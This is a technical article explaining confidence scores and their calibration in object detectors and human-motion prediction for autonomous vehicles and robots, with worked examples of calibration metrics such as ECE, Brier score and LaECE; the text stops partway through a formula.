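# Confidence as a measure of uncertainty in object detection and human motion prediction for autonomous systems

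## Confidence values and the systems that use them

In robotics and automated driving, a confidence value is a number, usually between 0 and 1, attached to a component's output to indicate how much the rest of the system should rely on it. For example, an image-recognition program may label part of an image as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9, and a drone sharing a room with a person may continually update a value for how well the person's steps have matched its predictions. Engineers use these values to determine when a machine brakes, observes the scene again or hands control to a human.

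Autonomous cars, drones and robots are cyber-physical systems, meaning that their software senses and acts on the physical world. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems*, also counts human components as part of the system. A learning-enabled component is a part whose behaviour is learned from data, such as a camera-based detector. *Assured Autonomy*, which describes a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, includes trained classifiers, control policies from reinforcement learning and learned models of a system's dynamics under this term. It also notes that common machine-learning techniques lack a mathematical framework that would guarantee correct behaviour, which is an obstacle to using such components where safety matters.

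Perception is an especially hard case. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) point out in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* that engineers can hardly write down a specification of what a network should recognise, so they specify it by example. The network's true error rate is above zero but unknown, and tests at design time can only estimate it with a single figure for all inputs. A confidence value is meant to improve on this by giving a separate figure for each input as it arrives.

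### A car approaches a pedestrian

When a woman walks towards the kerb ahead of an autonomous car on a city street, the car's detector, a neural network, draws boxes around the objects in each camera image and gives each box a class label and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next, so that the car has one pedestrian with a position and a speed. A motion forecast then estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. This may be an occupancy forecast, which gives the probability that she will be at each place at each future time. The planner picks a path and a speed that keep the chance of a collision acceptably low, and the brakes carry out the plan.

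Each component works only with the output of the one before it. Suppose the detector discards any detection that scores below 0.5, its operating threshold, and it gives the woman a score of 0.4. The tracker then has nothing to link, and the planner plans as if the road were empty. If the detector instead passes on the box without the score, the forecast treats a doubtful detection as certain. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this propagated error and warns that uncertainty accumulates along the pipeline. Other kinds of faults also propagate, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) mentions trackers that swap the identities of two people and maps with false elements.

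One remedy is to pass the uncertainty along with the data. The system in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) gives its planner the probabilities of other road users' intentions, the spread of each trajectory forecast, and the error in the car's estimate of its own position. Collision avoidance got worse when the system neglected any one of them. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two pipelines that propagate different amounts of uncertainty. They ran both on nuPlan, a planning benchmark, in closed loop, so the simulated car's actions affected what it encountered next. The pipeline that passed perception uncertainty to the planner generalised better to complex scenarios. However, passing uncertainty along helps only if the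 next component interprets the values correctly, and Shah and colleagues caution that a planner that uses uncertainty may be sensitive to errors in those values.

### Five things called confidence

Engineers use the one word for at least five quantities, and in the pedestrian example all five can be present at once.

- A confidence score is the raw number that the detector attaches to its box, and until somebody compares it with outcomes it describes only the network's own arithmetic.
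- A calibrated probability is about a frequency in the world: of all the boxes that receive 0.9, about 90 percent do contain a pedestrian.
- A coverage rate is about a procedure, since conformal prediction at 95 percent produces sets of answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that contain the true answer in at least 95 percent of cases over the long run.
- Model confidence, written β, is about the fit between a person's actions and the machine's model of her, and it can take any value from 0 upwards, so it is not a probability at all.
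- Confidence in a safety assumption is an estimate of the probability that some condition behind a safety argument holds, for instance that the detector places pedestrians to within half a metre.

These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose the woman, in full daylight, turns round to pick up a glove. The detector's score may correctly stay at 0.98 throughout, because she is clearly a pedestrian. Model confidence should fall, because turning round doesn't fit the forecast that she would cross the street by the shortest path. A planner that treated 0.98 as the probability that the forecast was right would brake too late if she then stepped out at an unexpected angle.

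β is traditionally called the rationality coefficient, which can wrongly suggest that a low value means the person is behaving irrationally. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed interpreting β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's motion. If a pedestrian walks around a puddle that the car has not detected, β may be low because the model doesn't include the puddle, even though the pedestrian is acting rationally.

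### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A confidence of 0.5 can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, including knowledge of which model is best. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers. The first is whether a coin will land heads or tails, for which even a perfect model of the coin gives only probabilities. The second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be just as unsure of the answer, but can find it in a dictionary.

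In object detection, the equivalent of the coin is a blur of grey pixels in rain at dusk that would look the same whether it was a person or a post. The equivalent of the Swahili word is a sharp, well-lit image of a person in a carnival costume of a kind that never occurred in the training data. Suppose an engineer trains four networks on the same data from different random starting points. All four return 0.5 for the blur, while two return 1 and two return 0 for the person in costume. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't show that the networks disagreed about the person in costume.

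The same thing happens in the general formula. A Bayesian prediction averages over all hypotheses $h$ that the data $D$ leave open:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid D)\, dh$$

The integral combines the noise in $p(y \mid x, h)$ with the ignorance represented by the spread of $p(h \mid D)$. To tell them apart, a system has to keep more than the result, such as the spread across networks. A single network that outputs one score may give the costume a more misleading score than 0.5, because ordinary training does not ensure middling scores for unfamiliar inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, one with 83 percent certainty and the other with 88 percent.

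The source of the uncertainty matters when the car can postpone part of its decision, as it frequently can. The car can slow down and take more images, so it helps to know whether more information would resolve the doubt. If the car must act immediately, the source may not matter, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often argue this way. The source also matters to engineers, because more training pictures of costumes would reduce only the uncertainty caused by having too few of them.

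The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Uncertainty is usually called epistemic if more information can reduce it and aleatoric if it cannot. The grey smear is irreducible only if the system has just that one image; a second sensor, or the next image from ten metres closer, may show a person plainly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when a learner has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has two. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means, more narrowly, uncertainty about the model's parameters after training, which a larger training set would reduce.

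### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. If $\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, a perfectly calibrated network satisfies

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

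Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, then, about 80 should be right.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al., 2021) describes confidence as an emerging key concept for expressing uncertainty in learning-enabled systems, and gives object detection and human motion prediction as examples. It calls poorly calibrated confidence a major issue, especially in neural networks. For detection, it cites *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021). The network in that paper classifies traffic signs without drawing bounding boxes, but the paper's criticism applies to such classifiers generally, because their outputs look like probabilities and tend to be too high.

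Much of the concern about overconfidence goes back to Guo and colleagues. On a standard set of small images, the average confidence of a 5-layer network designed in 1998 closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. They suggest that this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined newer model families. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) summarizes the result: a model's structure affects calibration more than its size does, and some recent models are among the best calibrated. Each network should therefore be tested for overconfidence. Even a good test result may not hold in use, because calibration tends to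 deteriorate under distribution shift, when the images in use differ from those in the test.

Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two outputs share exactly the same value, and the definition cannot be checked point by point. The usual way round this is to sort $n$ outputs into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence. For each bin one computes the fraction of correct outputs, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

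$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, needs no bins. For a yes-or-no event it is the mean squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

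$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

With more than two classes, one common version averages over the classes as well. Lower is better for all three measures.

Suppose a detector marks 200 boxes as pedestrians. It gives 100 of them a score of 0.9, and 80 of those contain a pedestrian. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.6, and 60 of those do. The gaps between score and observed frequency are 0.10 and 0, and each group has half the weight, so the ECE is 0.05 and the maximum calibration error is 0.10. The Brier score is 0.205. For a car, the maximum calibration error may be more useful than the ECE, because the detector is overconfident only at the high score, where a planner would rely on it most. The maximum is also more sensitive to noise, because a bin with few outputs can show a large gap by chance.

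### Why calibration is not enough

In this example, 140 of the 200 boxes, or 70 percent, contain a pedestrian. A forecaster that ignored the images and always output 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated, because all its outputs would fall in one bin, where the observed frequency is 0.7. The table compares this forecaster with the original detector and with a corrected detector that outputs 0.8 where the original output 0.9.

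| Confidence stated | ECE | Maximum calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6 (original detector) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.205 |
| 0.8 or 0.6 (corrected detector) | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.7 always (base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |

The lazy forecaster has a better ECE than the original detector and the same ECE as the corrected one. It is still useless to a planner, because it gives every box the same confidence, so any threshold keeps all 200 boxes or discards all 200. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher numbers to the boxes that do contain a pedestrian. The Brier score, where lower is better, takes discrimination into account. Lane explains that scores of this type equal a calibration term, minus a term for discrimination (often called resolution), plus a term for the difficulty of the data. For the original detector, this is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205. The lazy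 forecaster's calibration and discrimination terms are both zero, so its score is 0.210.

Calibration is measured over a chosen group of cases, so a detector can also be well calibrated over a whole set of images but poorly calibrated for the conditions a system is operating in. Suppose a detector assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 boxes, 800 by day and 200 by night, and that 95 percent of the daytime boxes and 70 percent of the nighttime boxes are correct. In total, 900 boxes (760 + 140) are correct, which matches the confidence of 0.9. At night, however, the detector is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

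Rare events are also a problem for ECE. Lane warns that it stays small when the probabilities are small, even if the estimates are wrong by a large factor, because it measures absolute differences. Fisac and colleagues let their drone accept a plan only if its estimated chance of collision was at most 1 percent. If such a planner estimates 0.2 percent when the true chance is 2 percent, it approves a plan with twice the permitted risk, but the calibration gap is only 0.018, well under the pedestrian detector's 0.05.

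## How an object detector produces a confidence score

An object detector scores thousands of candidate boxes in each image and discards nearly all of them. Designs differ in how they do this and in what event the final score refers to.

### From the image to the list

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) presents a two-stage detector that carries out the steps one at a time. Given an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a neural network first computes a coarse grid of visual features with about 60 by 40 positions. At each position the detector places nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for roughly 20,000 in total. For each anchor it outputs a corrected box and an objectness score, an estimate of the probability that the anchor contains an object of any class. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000 boxes, and the detector passes up to 300 of them,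 those with the highest objectness scores, to the second stage.

The second stage, summarised in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016), processes each of these regions separately. It adjusts the region's coordinates again and applies a softmax, which gives the object classes and an extra background class positive scores that add up to 1. One region might get 0.63 for pedestrian, 0.27 for cyclist and 0.10 for background. The detector then removes duplicate detections within each class, discards those that score below its operating threshold and outputs the rest.

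Detectors usually remove duplicate boxes with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that is left. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two pedestrian boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one is 4 pixels to the right of the other, they share 3,600 pixels and cover 4,400, so their IoU is 0.82. If the IoU limit is 0.7 and the boxes score 0.63 and 0.55, the method keeps the first and deletes the second. The first box's score stays at 0.63 no matter how many overlapping boxes are deleted. If the second box was a different person walking close behind the first, the detector misses that person.

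Faster R-CNN uses objectness only to select candidates. Other detectors multiply it into the final score. If objectness is 0.9 and the probability of a pedestrian, given that there is an object, is 0.7, then

$$P(\text{pedestrian}) = P(\text{object}) \times P(\text{pedestrian} \mid \text{object}) = 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63.$$

This is correct only if 0.7 is conditional on the box containing an object. If 0.7 already accounts for the chance that the box is empty, the product counts that chance twice.

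### What training makes the score mean

The original YOLO, a one-stage detector from *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), multiplies in this way, but its 0.9 also reflects how well the box fits the object. The network divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes in each cell. Training pushes a box's confidence towards its IoU with the true box, or towards 0 if the cell has no object, so the confidence represents the probability of an object times the expected IoU. A value of 0.9 can mean that an object is certainly there and the box fits it with an IoU of 0.9. In that case the probability of a pedestrian is 0.7, and the final score is lower, at 0.63, only because the box is slightly off.

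Faster R-CNN accounts for box quality in its training labels. An anchor is labeled as an object if its IoU with a true box is above 0.7 (or is the highest for that box) and as background if its IoU is below 0.3 with every true box. Training ignores the anchors in between, so an anchor that half covers a pedestrian has no target objectness score.

Transformer detectors again changed what the score refers to. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which outputs a fixed number of boxes and has a "no object" class for those it doesn't need. During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one predicted box, and every unpaired box has "no object" as its correct answer. The score therefore refers to whether a box is the one assigned to an object. A second box on the same pedestrian should score low even if it fits well,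 so DETR doesn't need non-maximum suppression.

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on non-maximum suppression. YOLO26 itself has one output branch that learns a single box per object and an optional branch that learns many, so even within one network, scores can refer to two different events depending on which branch produced them.

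Weighting the training loss also shifts the score. Most of DETR's predicted boxes match no object, so its training divides the "no object" part of the classification loss by 10 to keep it from dominating. If a network minimised this loss perfectly, its odds in favour of an object would be ten times too high. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the true odds would be 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29 percent. Real networks don't reach this optimum, but the calculation shows that a score can be far from the actual frequency of objects even when training works as intended.

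### Detectors that match images to text

Open-vocabulary detectors accept any phrase as a class, such as "person on a scooter", and score a region by how similar its features are to those of the text. If the phrase has several parts, the detector must combine their similarities into one score. *SL-Ground* (2026) lists averaging and taking the maximum as common choices. For a region with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, averaging gives 0.65 and taking the maximum gives 0.9.

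Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, found that these scores also tend to rise with object size. With the prompt fixed, the mean score of the detector GroundingDINO rose from 0.18 for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels to 0.52 for those of at least 96 by 96. Two other detectors showed the same tendency. Soon and Hsieh's explanation is that the features of a small region are averaged over fewer pixels, so noise moves them further from the features of the text. Part of the rise is justified, because GroundingDINO also detected large objects more accurately.

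To test the effect of the prompt, they kept the image and the box the same but made the prompt more general, for example from "a dog" to "a pet", "an animal" and "an object". The mean score across eight categories fell from 0.40 to 0.19. If the score were the probability that the prompt correctly described the object in the box, it could not have fallen, because every dog is an object. The score instead measures how closely the region resembles the phrase.

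SAM 3, a model from Meta that finds everything matching a short phrase, computes each candidate's confidence by multiplying two scores (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). The first estimates whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image, and the second rates the candidate's match to the concept, assuming the concept is present. A candidate with a match score of 0.9 gets a final score of 0.27 if the image-level score is 0.3. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that this happens with camouflaged objects, which another part of the network locates but the low image-level score suppresses.

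A score of 0.8 can be an expected overlap, a share of a softmax, the output of a network trained with a reweighted loss, or a degree of resemblance. Developers may not notice these differences because mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure of accuracy, uses the scores only to rank the boxes. Halving every score would leave mAP unchanged. The differences matter when a system combines scores from different sources. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), replacing the scores of only some boxes with scores from another source lowered mAP by 0.019 because the two sets had no common scale. Recalibrating scores on held-out data can put them on a common scale.

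### Confidence in the box's position

A detector may be sure that it sees a pedestrian and unsure where she ends, for example because a parked car hides her legs. A class score cannot express this. One remedy is to have the network output a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each of the four box coordinates, and to train both with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For a true coordinate $x$, leaving out a constant, this is

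$$L = \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

The first term is the squared error divided by twice the variance, so an error adds less to the loss where the network has predicted a large spread. With this term alone, the network could minimize the loss by predicting an infinite variance. The second term prevents this because it grows with the spread. If the predicted left edge is 6 pixels from the true one, the loss is 5.2 for $\sigma = 2$, 2.3 for $\sigma = 6$ and 3.0 for $\sigma = 20$. The loss is lowest when the spread matches the typical error, so the network can learn to predict uncertainty without annotators having to label it.

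The variance mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty from sources such as blur or a hidden edge. Like a class score, it can be misleading for unfamiliar objects. It also relies on the errors being roughly Gaussian. Conformal prediction can widen a box to reach a chosen coverage rate without that assumption.

### Ensembles and dropout sampling

The four networks that disagreed about the person in costume were an ensemble, and such disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It works for box coordinates too. If network $m$ in an ensemble of $M$ predicts mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$ for a coordinate, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the combined variance is

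$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The total variance of an ensemble's prediction is the average noise variance that the networks predict plus the variance between their predictions. Suppose five networks each predict a standard deviation of 3 pixels, which is a variance of 9. If they place the left edge of a familiar pedestrian at 398, 399, 400, 401 and 402, the total variance is 9 + 2 = 11. If they place the left edge of a person in an unfamiliar costume at 380, 390, 400, 410 and 420, it is 9 + 200 = 209, although each network's predicted standard deviation is unchanged.

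Dropout sampling gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and all units are normally on when the network is in use. Dropout sampling continues the random switching during use and runs the same image through the network many times. This avoids training and storing several networks, but the spread depends on the share of units the engineer chose to switch off.

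In detection, both methods need an additional step to decide which boxes from the separate runs refer to the same object. Repeated runs also take longer. The largest YOLO26 model needs 11.8 milliseconds per image on the graphics processor that Jocher and colleagues used. At that speed, five networks run one after another would take 59 milliseconds. Thirty dropout passes would take 354 milliseconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels almost 5 metres. Running them in parallel is faster but requires more chips and power, and a dropout system can save time by repeating only the layers after the first dropout layer. Neither method helps if all the runs make the same mistake, which is possible because they depend on the same training images.

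### Why a missed object has no score

Every score discussed so far belongs to a box, so the planner receives no low score as a warning when the detector misses a pedestrian. The detector may miss her because no candidate box fitted her, because her box scored below the threshold, or because non-maximum suppression deleted it. Suppose ten pedestrians are in view and the detector lists six, all correctly and all with a score of 1. Its ECE over the listed boxes is 0 even though it missed four people, so high scores on those boxes don't show that the space between them is safe.

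A probability calculated from values inside the network can be wrong. For example, a segmentation network assigns each pixel a probability of being road. Multiplying these to get the probability that a whole region is road treats the pixels as independent. If each pixel has a probability of 0.999, the product is 0.37 for 1,000 pixels and 0.14 for 2,000. But one object covers many neighbouring pixels, so errors come in clusters and the true probability can be much higher.

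### A detector that scores empty space

Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, built a detector around the missing quantity. Their conditional marked point process model treats the centres of objects as random points in the image. "Conditional" means that the distribution depends on the image, and the "marks" are the width, height and class attached to each point. For every pixel location $\xi$ the network outputs an intensity $\lambda(\xi)$. The integral of the intensity over a region $A$ is the expected number of object centres there, and under a Poisson distribution the probability of none is

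$$P(\text{no centre in } A) = \exp\left(-\int_A \lambda(\xi)\, d\xi\right)$$

If the expected number of object centres in the region is 0.05, the probability that it contains none is 0.95. The model still treats separate regions as independent given the image, but it avoids the collapse that comes from multiplying pixel probabilities because it counts each object once, at its centre.

For an image with $n$ true objects at $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, the training loss is

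$$\ell = \int \lambda(\xi)\, d\xi - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \lambda(\xi_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(\text{size}_i, \text{class}_i \mid \xi_i)$$

The integral penalises predicted intensity anywhere in the image, including on clear road, so the model also learns from empty space. The middle term rewards high intensity at true object centres, and the last term rewards accurate sizes and classes. To produce an ordinary list of boxes without non-maximum suppression, the system integrates the intensity over the whole image to get the expected number of objects. It then takes that many peaks, blanking a 32 by 32 pixel square around each.

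A region that contains no object's centre may still be occupied, since a bus centred outside it can extend into it. The model therefore also calculates the probability that no object's box overlaps the region. To do this, it adds up the intensity of all centres outside the region, weighted by the probability that a box centred there would be large enough to reach it. The box sizes follow a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian. All boxes share one spread, which the researchers set after training from the average size error.

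The researchers tested the model on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from German cities, with 2,975 training and 500 validation images. In each validation image they placed 50 random rectangles of a fixed area and compared the predicted probability that each rectangle was free with whether it was. The table gives the ECE of three network architectures for rectangles of 1,000 pixels, about 0.05 percent of the image. The researchers fitted Platt scaling, a form of recalibration, on a fifth of the validation images and only for this rectangle size.

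| Network | Segmentation: all road | Segmentation after Platt scaling | Point process: no centre | Point process: no box overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.2245 | 0.0544 | 0.0029 | 0.0842 |
| HRNet | 0.1443 | 0.0212 | 0.0019 | 0.1050 |
| SegFormer | 0.0593 | 0.0159 | 0.0018 | 0.0737 |

The errors for centres are very low, but a low error is easy to achieve on this event. When Riedlinger and colleagues derived empty-space probabilities from Faster R-CNN by multiplying its scores, the ECE was 0.9915. Such products are close to 0, so an error that large implies that about 99 percent of the rectangles were empty. A constant forecast of 99 percent would therefore also have an ECE near 0. Platt scaling reduced Faster R-CNN's ECE to 0.0023 at this size, but the gain disappeared at other sizes. The point process does better than a constant forecast, since its calibration plot shows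 probabilities across the whole range, mostly close to the observed frequencies.

Overlap with a box is the more useful event for a driver to know about, but the results for it are mixed. The point process has a lower error than plain segmentation with two of the architectures and a higher error with SegFormer. Segmentation after Platt scaling has a lower error than the point process with all three. The comparison is imperfect because "all road" is a stricter condition than "no box overlaps". The point process has the advantage of needing no separate correction for each size of region. On VisDrone, a set of drone images, its error for overlap was higher, at 0.15 for the same area.

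The model is also less accurate than Faster R-CNN, with an mAP on Cityscapes of between 49 and 55 percent compared with 59 percent. The DeepLabv3+ version is slower too, processing 16 images per second compared with 29 for a comparable Faster R-CNN. The model has trouble with large objects close to the camera because their intensity extends beyond the blanked square. The regions are patches of the image, so a planner would still have to work out which part of the road each one corresponds to.

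Riedlinger and colleagues point out that the probability of empty space covers only aleatoric uncertainty. The intensity may be low for an obstacle unlike anything in the training data, so the region may look empty and safe. They also averaged five copies of the DeepLabv3+ model trained from different random starts. This raised mAP from an average of 51.5 to 54.3 percent, but the ECE for overlap was 0.10, no better than the single model's 0.084.

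## Measuring and correcting the calibration of detection scores

Most detectors output only a list of scored boxes. Engineers can compare these scores with hand-labelled images and then adjust the scores. For an image classifier, they compare confidence with accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. Accuracy has no obvious equivalent for a detector, because a detector is also correct wherever there is no object and it outputs no box, and the list doesn't record those cases.

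### Precision at a chosen overlap

Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, replaced accuracy with precision, the share of output boxes that are correct. They could not use recall, the share of true objects that the detector finds, because a missed object has no score to compare or correct. A box counts as correct ($M = 1$) if its class is right and its IoU with a true box exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5. A detector is then perfectly calibrated if

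$$P(M = 1 \mid \hat{P} = p,\ \hat{Y} = y,\ \hat{R} = r) = p$$

for every confidence $p$, class $y$ and box $r$, where $r$ contains the box's position and size.

A detector's measured calibration depends on the IoU threshold used to count a box as correct. Suppose a detector gives 100 pedestrian boxes a score of 0.9, and 90 of them have an IoU above 0.5 with a true box, but only 70 have an IoU above 0.75. The gap between confidence and precision is then 0 at the 0.5 threshold and 0.2 at the 0.75 threshold.

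Averaging the error over several IoU limits, as accuracy benchmarks do, doesn't solve this. A box with an IoU of 0.6 should score 1 under a limit of 0.5 and 0 under a limit of 0.75, so its average error is 0.5 whatever its score. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) advises against such averaging for this reason.

### Which boxes count

Low-scoring boxes can make a detector look well calibrated. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) reports that images in COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, contain 7.3 labelled objects on average, but a detector called ATSS outputs 86.4 boxes per image. Most of the surplus boxes score close to 0 and match no object, so their scores are nearly right. If 10 boxes have a calibration error of 0.2 and another 90 have none,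 the average error is only 0.02. When Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel dummy boxes with a score of 0 to the output of real detectors, the calibration error fell although detection was no better.

Researchers therefore discard boxes below a threshold before they measure calibration, and many use 0.30 for every detector. Kuzucu and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors by calibration can depend on this threshold. Of the five detectors they compared, RS R-CNN had the worst calibration at 0.30 and the best at 0.70. They prefer to set each detector's threshold where its localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error is lowest. This error combines penalties for false boxes, missed objects and badly fitting boxes. Oksuz and colleagues had earlier found this point to be around 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, which left about six boxes per image in both cases.

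The direction of the calibration error can even change during post-processing, the steps that remove duplicate and weak boxes. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that Faster R-CNN's class probabilities were too low before these steps and too high after them.

### Errors that depend on position and size

Küppers and colleagues found that the calibration of R-FCN, a two-stage detector, got worse towards the edges of the image and varied with the width and height of the box. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb often enters the image at its edge, so the scores may be least reliable for the pedestrians a driving system most needs to detect.

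A measure with bins for confidence alone can miss this. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.8 to 100 boxes in the middle of the image, 90 of them correct, and to 100 boxes at the edge, 70 of them correct. The errors cancel and the measured gap is 0. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) of Küppers and colleagues avoids this by also sorting the boxes by position and size. Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023), in *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, state it as

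$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{n=1}^{N_{\text{total}}} \frac{|I(n)|}{|D|}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(n) - \text{conf}(n)\bigr|$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of boxes, $|I(n)|$ is the number in bin $n$, and $\text{prec}(n)$ and $\text{conf}(n)$ are the precision and mean confidence of the boxes in that bin. In the example, separate bins for the middle and the edge give a D-ECE of 0.10.

Ten bins for confidence and five each for horizontal position, vertical position, width and height combine into 6,250 bins. A test set with 15,000 boxes would average 2.4 boxes per bin, so chance alone would produce large gaps. Later papers, including the one by Kuzucu and colleagues, often use the name D-ECE for a version with bins for confidence only, so two published values may not be comparable. From here on, D-ECE means the confidence-only version.

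### Including the fit of the box

D-ECE treats a correct box with an IoU of 0.51 the same as one with an IoU of 0.95. Oksuz and colleagues proposed a localisation-aware error, LaECE, which compares confidence with the product of precision and the mean IoU of the correct boxes. For $K$ classes and $J$ bins,

$$\text{LaECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|D_j^c|}{|D^c|}\,\bigl|\text{conf}^c(j) - \text{prec}^c(j)\times\text{IoU}^c(j)\bigr|$$

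They use 25 bins and average over the classes, so that a rare class such as buses counts as much as cars.

A bin with a mean confidence of 0.9, a precision of 0.9 and a mean IoU of 0.75 has a D-ECE gap of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and a LaECE gap of 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.225. Both results are correct, because D-ECE compares confidence with precision alone, while LaECE compares it with precision multiplied by mean IoU.

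If a detector does well on LaECE, its confidence scores combine the probability that an object is present with how well the box fits. A score of 0.675 may belong to boxes that are correct 90 percent of the time with an IoU of 0.75, or to boxes that are correct 67.5 percent of the time and fit perfectly. A planner that must decide whether to brake for a person would benefit from distinguishing these cases, which it could do if the detector gave one value for presence and another for the position of the box.

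LaECE also counts a box just below the IoU limit as 0. Kuzucu and colleagues removed the limit in a variant called LaECE₀, which compares confidence with the mean IoU of all boxes and counts only boxes that touch no object as 0. They illustrate the difference with an image of two cars, whose boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The table shows the score that would minimise the error for each box alone.

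| Measure | Box with IoU 0.74 | Box with IoU 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| D-ECE, IoU limit 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| LaECE, IoU limit 0.5 | 0.74 | 0 |
| LaECE₀, no limit | 0.74 | 0.48 |

### A definition without bins

Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, put these measures into one framework. They define the correctness of a box as $Z = \psi(\text{IoU})$, where the link function $\psi$ converts overlap into a value from 0 to 1. For each class, calibration then means that

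$$E[Z \mid \hat{S} = s] = s$$

for every score $s$. If $\psi$ jumps from 0 to 1 at an IoU of 0.5, this is calibration against precision. If $\psi$ leaves the IoU unchanged, confidence should match the expected overlap. Popordanoska and colleagues equate the unchanged IoU with the definition of Oksuz and colleagues. Strictly, the two agree only when the IoU limit is 0, as in LaECE₀, because a limit of 0.5 would turn the 0.48 of the second car into 0.

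They also estimate the error without bins. With ten equal bins, a box that scores 0.81 shares a bin with one at 0.89 but not with one at 0.79. Their method instead compares each box with all the others and gives more weight to those with similar scores. A kernel gives each pair of boxes $i$ and $j$ a weight $k_{ij}$ that shrinks as their scores move apart. For $n$ boxes with scores $s_i$ and correctness $z_i$, the estimate is

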